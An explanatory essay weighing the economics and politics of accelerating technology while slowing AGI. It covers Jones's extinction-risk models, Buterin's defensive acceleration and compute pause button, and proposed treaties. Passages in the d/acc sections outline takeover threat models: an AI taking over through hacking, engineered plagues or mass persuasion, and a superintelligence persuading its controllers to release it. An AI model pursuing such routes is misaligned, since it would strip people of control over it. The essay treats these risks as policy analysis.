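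Alexander thinks technology in general has been a wonderful bet. Some refrigerants and medicines did harm, but people are far better off than if nobody had tried to invent them. Those inventions risked only part of what humanity had, so it could recover from the failures. But he argues that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%".

One objection to the comparison is that the Kelly rule does not apply to everyone. It suits a gambler with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling his money is worth the same amount whether he starts with a thousand dollars or a million. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* explains that a gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything every time, even though he will almost certainly go broke. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to reason this way about the world.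 When Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one, he was prepared to play it repeatedly.

Few people go as far as Bankman-Fried. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* defends staking all the money you plan to give to charity on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it, but the same post rejects his answer about the Earth and excludes bets that could badly hurt others. If one donor goes broke, other donors' wins make up for the loss. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* argues more generally that averages are a good guide when many bettors can pool their results, as investors do through an index fund. Humanity can't do this because it has no other civilisations to pool with.

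A more serious problem is that the Kelly rule is too strict to guide policy on extinction. Under the rule, nobody should stake everything unless winning is certain, however large the prize, so somebody who applied it literally would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction in return for curing every disease. Refusing also has risks. Alexander himself, as the previous section described, thinks a century without AI would probably end in death or steep decline. Critics can also argue that AI research is a long series of small bets, and that someone following the Kelly rule would make some of them and stake more if they went well. That is good advice as long as each bet can fail without ruining everyone. The comparison therefore explains why a risk to everything is worse than a risk to part, but deciding how large a risk is tolerable requires a different method.

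### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI makes people much richer if it does not kill them all, and calculates the largest chance of extinction at which developing it would still be worthwhile.

The result depends on how much extra wealth benefits people who already have some. Jones scores a year of life with the function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is a person's consumption that year and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which is logarithmic utility. Being dead scores zero, and Jones adds the constant ū so that being alive scores higher.

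In his simpler model, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g, and each year brings a chance δ (delta) of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). One more year is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

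Jones then tries growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction, a risk figure he says he made up. With these numbers, society should keep going until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never start under either utility function.

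Jones's society with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, but a Kelly bettor, whose utility is also logarithmic, accepts no chance of going broke. The logarithm of zero dollars is minus infinity, so for the bettor no prize can make up for that risk, whereas Jones assigns death a utility of zero, which makes extinction a huge but finite loss.

In his second model, humanity takes a risk once, when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in four cases.

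| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a year of life at today's American standard scores 6, and the column for infinite consumption shows that no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. Someone already living at that standard would therefore gain little from even unlimited wealth. Jones, like many economists, prefers values of γ above 1, partly because lower values imply that society should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite riches.

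Longer lives change the answer because they are the same kind of good as survival. People who halve their risk of dying from disease can accept some extra risk of dying from AI and still live longer on average. Jones assumes a very large improvement, with average life expectancy doubling from 100 years to 200. If AI delivered that, a one-in-four chance of extinction would be worth taking even when γ is 3.

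Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the future counts for more, because extinction would destroy all of it. If AI does lengthen lives, every future generation benefits too, and with very little discounting Jones finds a risk of about 90 per cent acceptable. That figure is so high partly because the birth rate is fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

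Jones's formula compares AI with what would happen without it, so the better the alternative, the less risk AI is worth. If γ is 2 and AI offers infinite consumption, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 7.1 per cent when ordinary growth is 2 per cent, and 4.8 per cent if reforms to housing, energy and science raise growth to 4 per cent. Medical progress has a much larger effect. If AI would halve the death rate, the tolerable risk is 30 per cent, but it falls to about 6 per cent if ordinary research could do the same. Successfully accelerating everything else would therefore weaken the case for gambling on AGI, though someone who doubts that medicine can make such progress without AGI would still put the tolerable risk near 30 per cent.

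People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do and would take a larger risk to get it, so a halt agreed by wealthy countries would overrule some people who might want to go ahead. Jones (2025) asks in later slides whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If AI founders have nearly logarithmic preferences (a risk aversion, γ, close to 1) and most of the public has a γ of 2 or 3, a founder could sincerely think a 20 per cent risk was worth taking when most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

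The model leaves out two things that favour caution. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many would say extinction is worse because nobody is left to recover. It also includes only two options, using the AI or not using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while researchers lower the risk, and to make the calculation only when they can lower it no further.

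In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the amounts Americans already pay to avoid small risks of death. These imply that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A government could accept this and still oppose a pause, because spending on safety might reduce the risk more than a delay would.

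### Is the exception just another over-reaction?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, disputes the case for making an exception of AGI. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2024), he argues that societies usually regulate technologies too heavily, and that he finds it hard to name one they clearly regulate too lightly. He expects AI to follow the pattern, so he thinks people who campaign for more AI regulation are likely to push governments further past the right amount.

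Many supporters of the except-AGI position already accept his starting point, so he challenges them to explain why they trust an instinct about AI that they distrust about flats and reactors.

Advocates reply that Barnett's base rate comes from technologies that could not have ended civilisation. Elmore adds in *The technology bucket error* that people who celebrate the record of technology tend to leave out weapons. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, and she asks whether the world is worse off for it. The record is also skewed, since nobody would be around to study it if an earlier invention had killed everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Barnett more directly by naming synthetic biology and gain-of-function research (which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous) as under-regulated.

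A commenter on Elmore's essay objected that nobody can choose a narrower comparison for AGI until an AGI exists to examine. Until then, the commenter argued, the sensible comparison is with all technology, the largest class available, which has a good record. But a larger class gives a better estimate only if its members resemble the new case in the way that matters. Adding a thousand safe kitchen appliances to the class would do little to improve an estimate of the danger from a machine that can outthink its makers.

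A base rate for over-regulation measures how often governments err, not how much harm each error does. A policy that restrains twenty technologies, nineteen of them needlessly, can still be right if the twentieth would have been fatal. Barnett's evidence is more useful for correcting forecasts. People have often exaggerated new dangers, so a forecaster might cut an estimated 10 per cent chance of extinction to 3 per cent. In Jones's model with 10 per cent growth and no gain in lifespan, that cut would turn a bad gamble into a good one if γ is 2, but not if γ is 3.

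Barnett (2026) made a fuller case two years later in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He says that aeroplanes, lifts, anaesthesia and electrical systems became safe because people used them at scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects the same of AI, so he doubts that a pause would make it much safer. A commenter called titotal agreed that people learn this way, but pointed out that they learn less well when change is very quick. That would support releasing new models more slowly, but not a halt. Learning from failures also offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

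He also argues that extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid because the AI would survive and might build a civilisation of its own. On this view, the loss would be the eight billion people alive now, not every future mind. But the case for an exception doesn't depend on counting future minds, and Jones's calculation about safety spending leaves them out.

Barnett would accept delaying AGI by a year if that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not delaying it by ten years to lower the risk by one point, because of the people who would die waiting for better medicine. The remaining disagreement is about numbers, especially how much safer a year of delay would make AI.

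### Where does the list of exceptions end?

Greenblatt's examples are a problem for both the slogan and Barnett. If AGI is an exception because its failure could be global and final, an engineered virus may be one too. Jones connects the two in slides for an August 2025 talk, describing someone using a future AI model to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. He adds that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare.

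A workable criterion needs to cover such cases without covering every technology that frightens people. One possibility is to make an exception of a technology if a single failure could credibly spread across the world before anyone could contain it and leave humanity unable to recover. The chance of such a failure must also be too large for the benefits to justify.

A danger has to be more than imaginable to count as credible. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. That was a good answer, so the collider does not belong on the list of exceptions.

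The position does not treat nuclear power as an exception either. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed people, forced hundreds of thousands from their homes and scattered fallout over much of Europe, but it could not have spread to reactors around the world. Engineers later modified the other reactors of the same design. Nuclear weapons are a separate matter, and governments already restrict them.

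Engineered pathogens are the hard case for this criterion. A virus copies itself, and one that spreads for three weeks before anyone falls ill could be everywhere before doctors noticed it. It is less certain whether humanity could recover. Buterin thinks a pandemic would leave survivors who could rebuild, and if he is right, pathogens narrowly miss the criterion. Mirror-image bacteria, built from reversed versions of life's molecules, could be worse because immune systems might not recognise them. The last part of the criterion helps here, because an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily offers much less than the growth and long lives in Jones's model, so even a very small chance of catastrophe is too high. The ban should cover those experiments and leave the rest of biotechnology alone.

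Superintelligence meets the criterion if its goals could turn out badly wrong and its makers could not correct them. Its potential benefits are also the largest of the three, so the size of the risk matters much more in the argument about AI than in the argument about viruses. AGI belongs on the list only if it can quickly help build its successors, or if thousands of copies can act together. Otherwise its mistakes would be like a human expert's, confined to one laboratory or office at a time.

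So a consistent supporter wants to accelerate everything except superintelligence, whatever leads quickly to it, and a few kinds of biological experiment. Sceptics will say that this list of exceptions can soon grow much longer. The criterion provides grounds for objecting to each new entry, but a legislature can ignore it.

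## How does it differ from defensive acceleration?

Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, resembles the except-AGI position in that he wants most technology to move faster and fears superintelligence, but he chooses what to speed up differently. Supporters of the except-AGI position speed up everything by default and argue about the exceptions, while Buterin asks whether each technology helps people protect themselves and whether it spreads power or concentrates it. He therefore opposes some technologies that the except-AGI position allows, and he would rather build a means of stopping AI in an emergency than stop it now.

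### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin tells effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that d/acc is largely a new brand for an idea they already have, called differential technology development. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom later restated the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as advice to hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. People who want AGI stopped put most weight on holding back dangerous technologies, while Buterin puts most on speeding up beneficial ones.

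One objection is that if something can be built, somebody will eventually build it. Bostrom himself conjectured that humanity will acquire every important capability that technology can provide, unless scientific effort nearly stops. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, replies that the order still matters even if the conjecture is true. He sees no strong reason why people had to cross oceans before they had vaccines, which would have prevented the epidemics that European ships took to the Americas. If engineers had built space rockets before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living away from Earth before nuclear war became possible. Nobody can check these guesses, but they show that a delay can be worthwhile even if it never becomes a ban. Likewise, if AGI is coming anyway, it still matters whether researchers learn to control it first.

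Sandberg had worked on this idea with four others. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, sorted helpful technologies by how they reduce a danger, and the peer-reviewed version appeared two years later as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They distinguish three kinds:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a coal plant, and since the 1960s coded locks have done it to American nuclear weapons.
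- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the dangerous technology as it is. Engineers are now replacing today's encryption with kinds that quantum computers should not be able to break, before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to try.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The nuclear locks also show why timing matters, since safety features that engineers add late often work badly. Sandberg notes that military officers resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

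The except-AGI position relies mostly on substitutes such as narrow AI, better reactors and smarter researchers, which its supporters hope can deliver most of what people want from AGI. Buterin relies mostly on defence, so he needs to show that people could withstand AGI more than that they could do without it.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives.

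People have a mixed record of predicting what technologies will do. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later drew on a translation when they designed a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, and he thought anyone could foresee that larger language models would make new kinds of scam possible. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI, which have too many uses for anyone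 to trace. This seriously limits attempts to sort good AI from bad by its effects.

It is sometimes possible to change when a technology arrives. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging example. Governments and companies kept investing while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. Sandberg expects money to have the most effect in neglected, unglamorous fields where the core technology already works.

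He also explains why speeding up is easier than holding back. If several well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each judges the risk for itself, the chance that at least one misjudges it grows with the number of laboratories. A helpful technology needs only one willing funder, so having more potential funders makes it more likely to be developed. A single foundation can pay for a vaccine, but slowing AGI requires restraint from every company and country able to build it. Buterin could start on d/acc without anyone's permission, while campaigners for a halt need others to agree to it.

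Differential technology development does not by itself imply slowing AI. Sandberg thinks the benefits of AI are so desirable that the most plausible way to avoid its dangers is to develop methods of making it safe. He also reports an argument that AI should perhaps be hurried, because a safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered viruses or dangerous nanotechnology if it arrived before them. He leaves that question open. Two people who accept Bostrom's advice can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AGI, depending on which danger each expects to come first.

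### Why Buterin favours defence

Buterin says the "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He starts with defence. Some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to resist, and he thinks the balance between them influences how people are governed.

His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold a great deal of power, referendums settle major decisions and many people do not know who the president is. This loose system survived among stronger neighbours partly because the mountains made the country hard to invade. He makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where communities lived for centuries without a state. The flat steppes of Eurasia had no such protection, and he calls them the opposite of a governance utopia. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, and a protector strong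 enough to keep them safe can stay in charge for good.

The mechanism is plausible, but two mountainous regions are weak evidence for it. Afghanistan is also hard to conquer and has rarely had a liberal government, so defence may help a free society survive without doing much to create one.

Buterin's everyday examples are more persuasive. If a vaccine is available quickly, officials have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. He admits that this approach does not suit every danger, since nobody wants to have to wear body armour.

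He divides defence into four areas:

1. Physical defence means missile shields, but also infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he values tools that let people live without long ones. He counts settlements on other planets too.
2. Biological defence means making the world a harder place for germs to spread. It includes air filters, cheap tests, early detection and far-UVC light, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs while people are in the room.
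3. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet. Phones with a separate security chip are one defence. Zero-knowledge proofs are another, and they let a person prove something, such as holding a valid passport, without revealing anything else.
4. Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is misleading whom. He likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum find them helpful.

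Buterin has done the most in biology. Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, has funded research on far-UVC light, air quality, vaccines and the early detection of epidemics, and insists that the results be open source. He wants the world to be able to go from the start of a pandemic to widely available vaccines or other protection within a month. In his 2025 follow-up, he imagines a virus in 2042 that is five times as severe as Covid-19 but dies out in two months. In this scenario, air filters already in place slow its spread, pocket air testers warn people to put on masks, and no lockdown is needed.

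### Superintelligence and the ten-year delay

None of this stops a superintelligence, as Buterin acknowledges in the essay. He considers the two usual plans for one and distrusts both.

One plan is to let only a single body, such as an international consortium, build the most advanced AI. Buterin thinks such a body would tend to become a small world government, and that people do not trust anyone with that power. In nine small social media polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or have AI delayed by ten years for everybody. The polls varied the platform and whether the group was a company, a government or a multinational body. In every poll, most respondents chose the delay, by at least two to one in seven of them.

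Buterin's polls were far from representative, because people who answer a blockchain founder's questions probably distrust central authority more than most. Still, his respondents consistently preferred a long wait to a monopoly, which is interesting because regulators often propose licensing a few trusted companies.

The other plan is to encourage many competing AIs so that none can dominate. Buterin finds this appealing but doubts that it would last, based on his experience with Ethereum. Its developers worked for years to stop any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent. That took constant effort, even though the programs were not improving themselves. He argues that an AI that could improve itself would soon pull ahead, and that once AIs were stronger than people, nobody could restore the balance.

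Buterin also has a worry that does not depend on extinction. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligence they would like to live in, by far the most common answer was the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. People there live in comfort for centuries, but machines called Minds make the important decisions, and Buterin thinks the humans are little more than pets. He also doesn't expect people to keep giving orders to a cleverer machine. He compares such a machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and would soon talk the child into signing a release. Many supporters of the except-AGI position would drop their objection if researchers proved that a superintelligence was safe, but Buterin would still worry about humans losing control.

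At one point in the essay, he comes very close to the except-AGI position. He wonders whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exemption for biomedical AI, might be more popular than licensing. Developers would have to publish the models that remained legal, so that everyone had access and nobody made large profits from them. But he does not think a ban could last, because he expects someone to build a superintelligence eventually unless a world government watches every small group with a few graphics chips.

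Buterin therefore prefers to build AI that extends human thought. The first step is tools such as image editors in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Much later, people might use biology to improve their brains directly, or copy their minds into computers. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to make researchers smarter, but they want governments to halt AGI while that happens, whereas Buterin wants people to join with AI as it improves. He also thinks "build, but choose carefully" would win over more developers than telling them to stop, which is what people worried about AI mostly do.

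### A pause held in reserve

Critics from the AI safety community replied that defensive acceleration would be fine if there were half a century to prepare. But if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow harmful ones. In *Vitalik's new article*, a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) acknowledged that he had offered only a vague call not to build dangerous superintelligence. He then set out what he would support if the danger were great and only five years away.

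Buterin remained wary of most regulation. Scott Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He did not think it threatened open-source AI, as its opponents claimed, but he thought the threshold was already out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for about $6 million, and newer models used more of their computing power when answering questions and less in training. The same criticism applies to Samuel Hammond's threshold. Buterin also thought armed forces were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety laws.

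The first measure he would accept is legal liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue those responsible, though it does little to restrain armies. He would start with users, to encourage them to choose AI that does what they ask over AI that acts by itself. Users may not have the money to pay for a disaster, so he would also consider making the companies that build or supply the AI liable. More unusually, he suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and power companies a reason to fix weak security.

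If liability were not enough, Vitalik Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in an emergency can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes his description of how this might work. Manufacturers would put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not name a particular machine, so the bodies could not exempt one country's data centres or its army from a shutdown.

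Buterin would exempt consumer devices. He thinks having to get a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops, and he doesn't want spy chips in people's homes.

The design partly answers Buterin's worry about central control, because the three bodies could only stop everybody at once, without favouring anyone. Any one of them could still halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power to give an institution when Buterin distrusts powerful institutions. The pause would also stop a laboratory designing vaccines on industrial chips, along with the companies building superintelligence, just when Buterin would most want better biological defences.

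One critic called the idea naive and said nobody could enforce it without military force. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be hard but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is hard to some extent. He prefers the "hard work of actually trying to cooperate", as Bitcoinist quotes him, to a race in which the United States wins and then forces China to accept limits.

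People who want AI stopped have proposed something similar. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, describe a global "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power through technical measures, hardware tracking and regulation. It is meant to prevent anyone from training dangerously powerful systems, whereas Buterin's version would sit unused until there were signs of trouble.

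The disagreement about timing became public in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Buterin replied that governments should build a pause button to use if the risks become more acute, rather than slow AI now. He also feared that limits aimed at the largest sites could hurt smaller, decentralised ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

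Waiting to pause gives up fewer benefits than stopping now if AI turns out well. But people would have to recognise the critical moment and agree on it within weeks or months, while the companies and governments with the most to lose from a pause argue that it has not come. A supporter of stopping now can fairly ask what evidence would persuade three international bodies to switch off most of the world's AI chips.

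### Six technologies, two rules

The table below compares how the two approaches treat six technologies. Buterin has not discussed all of them, so some entries in the right-hand column are inferences from his principles.

| Technology | Except-AGI position | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Speed up | Welcome, though neutral between attack and defence |
| Far-UVC light | Speed up | A high priority |
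| Housing | Speed up | No clear answer |
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, unless they could make a tyranny permanent | Hold back, especially robot armies |
| Protein-design AI | Speed up, as narrow AI | Speed up for vaccines, with safeguards against misuse |
| Frontier models | Slow or stop now | Steer towards tools, and be ready to pause |

Housing shows how much d/acc leaves out. Buterin originally asked whether a technology helps attackers or defenders, and new flats do little for either, so his question gives no reason to build them faster. His 2025 essay added technologies that help people prosper as well as survive, partly because defence alone does not make a good world. That leaves more room for homes, but his work still offers little to writers and politicians who want to reform zoning laws, and a government that followed only d/acc could make the air much cleaner without lowering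 rents.

Buterin says nuclear power helps people flourish and favours neither side in a conflict. He rates solar panels and batteries higher because they also spread control over energy and keep working when a grid fails.

The sharpest disagreement is over weapons. Taken literally, "everything except AGI" includes drones that choose their own targets, as long as the AI inside them is narrow. Buterin objects because robots, unlike soldiers, can't refuse orders. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk, loses his temper over insults on social media and sends a robot fleet across the border, all within two hours. He accepts that American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine in 2023, but he does not want to bet that the strongest military power will always be on the right side. His rule of favoring defense is hard to apply to drones, since a drone that stops an invading column could also lead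 one. A supporter of the except-AGI position could reach his conclusion for a different reason. If robot armies and AI surveillance could keep a regime in power for ever, that would count as an existential catastrophe.

Protein-design AI can help make a vaccine or a toxin. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that anyone could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the result within five days. Sandberg suggests speeding up development of the software that laboratories use to screen such orders, so that it can catch dangerous sequences that are not on any list of known pathogens and researchers can keep the design tools. The open-source models that Buterin favors make misuse harder to stop, because a developer who has published a model can't take it back from someone who misuses it.

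### Can defence be enough?

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work on policy at MIRI, make the most direct objection to d/acc in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. This is Peter Barnett, not Matthew Barnett, who opposes slowing AI. The paper considers defensive acceleration as a way to survive in a world where governments regulate AI lightly and powerful models eventually reach almost everyone, including terrorists.

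In that world, Barnett and Scher argue, defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Missiles and computer attacks might be manageable, but biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop, because a defender has to prepare for every pathogen and an attacker needs only one that gets through. Threats of retaliation, which have helped to prevent nuclear war, would not deter a terrorist who expects to die. The defences would also have to arrive quickly enough to keep up with weapons that AI was improving. Barnett and Scher call it reckless to rely on this, though they accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks. They add that controls on the supply of dangerous materials would help, but would require much more government involvement than d/acc's supporters have in mind.

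Buterin's best reply also comes from biology. Defenders can use clean air and far-UVC light without having to guess which germ is coming. Both would slow an engineered virus that spreads through the air, as they slow influenza.

He also never claimed that defence would work everywhere, and since January 2025 he has paired it with a pause. He argues that each makes up for a weakness in the other. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later, so a pause on industrial hardware can't last. In his view, people must therefore use the time to strengthen their defences. Laptops probably won't be able to train the largest models within five years, since that takes tens of thousands of chips working for months, but small machines can often run a finished model much sooner.

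Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world and matches a defence to each: cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and information defence against mass persuasion. A superintelligence might find attacks that people have not thought of, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defence could save anyone if researchers have not learned how to give such a machine the right goals.

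Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. This is close to Buterin's pause button, so the two sides agree more than the objection suggests. But Barnett and Scher expect governments to use the Off Switch for a halt that might last decades, until researchers understand AI well enough to continue safely. Buterin thinks long halts are unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most gains most. Enforcing one for decades would probably require governments to control ordinary computers as they became more powerful, which he designed his scheme to avoid. Barnett and Scher acknowledge part of this problem, rating a halt as carrying a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war but a medium risk of locking in a bad regime.

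A one- or two-year pause has the opposite weakness. A determined government might install air filters and far-UVC lamps in its hospitals, schools and stations in that time, but it could not install them in most of the world's buildings. The pause would also leave very little time to learn how to control a superintelligence, and cleaner air would not help with that.

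## What would other fields lose if frontier AI were held back?

The classic objection to selective slowing, which means holding back one technology while the others keep their pace, is that technologies depend on each other too much to slow just one. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and early computers, made this case in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He thought useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He argued that the branches of technology and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress could permanently stop a harmful branch.

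His evidence came from military secrecy. Governments had tried to keep classified research apart from open research, and in his experience the separation lasted perhaps five years. He guessed that a line between useful and harmful subjects within any field would disappear in about ten. If he was right, AI research would continue under other names during a halt to frontier AI, and rules written to stop it would also restrict the work of chemists and weather forecasters.

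Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that von Neumann's figures leave room for a few years of separation, which could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world. That answer supports a pause better than it supports a ban lasting decades. Von Neumann was also writing about knowledge, which spreads whenever people publish or change jobs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips as well, and governments can count them.

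### Ideas, chips and people

Economists can trace how ideas travel because patents cite the earlier inventions they build on. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million American patents to map which fields cited which between 1975 and 1994. The map predicted patenting after 1995. When the fields a technology had drawn on produced more patents, that technology later produced more too.

A slowdown in one field should therefore mainly affect the fields that borrow from it. The size of the effect is much harder to judge for AI. AGI would be a very large leap, and VoxEU's *Innovation network*, a column on the same research, leaves open whether large leaps behave like the ordinary advances in the data.

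Other sciences have already benefited from an important idea in AI research. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, a neural network design, to translate between languages. Engineers at DeepMind later used its central mechanism in AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's policy researchers, estimates that the transformer also cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about seven. The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. If it had been in force in 2017, its officials might have blocked the transformer, and biologists would have had to develop the idea themselves.

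MIRI's researchers call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope that their proposed restrictions will do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". The transformer gives reason to doubt that hope, because it was later used to study proteins, which nobody had in mind when judging its uses in 2017.

Chips are the other shared input. Scientists simulate molecules and forecast the weather on the same kinds of processor that AI companies buy by the hundred thousand. For the first few years, a halt to frontier training might help these scientists, since the largest buyers would stop bidding up the price of chips, electricity and engineers. Later it would hurt them, because those buyers also pay for the next generation of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists more efficient AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them among the subjects the draft treaty would restrict. This restriction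 would probably do more harm outside AI than any other part of the draft, and the harm would grow every year.

According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push frontier AI forward. If a few thousand of them moved to fusion or drug discovery, the effect on those fields would be noticeable. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, predicts instead that AI companies would put the same people to work on smaller and more specialised models.

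### Where the proposals draw the line

How much other fields lose depends on what a government would forbid. The best-known proposals draw the line in very different places.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Every weaker system, however general |
| *Keep The Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP, or running a model above 10^20 FLOP a second | Most current AI, with heavy liability for systems that are capable, general and autonomous |
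| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research on algorithms and chips | Existing models, small training runs and approved narrow uses |

A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, and the number used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be.

The statement dates from 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents it as a call for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, rather than for slower AI. Other fields would lose the least under this proposal, at least at first. But the statement sets no measurable limit, so a company training a larger general model could not tell whether it was breaking the ban until training was finished.

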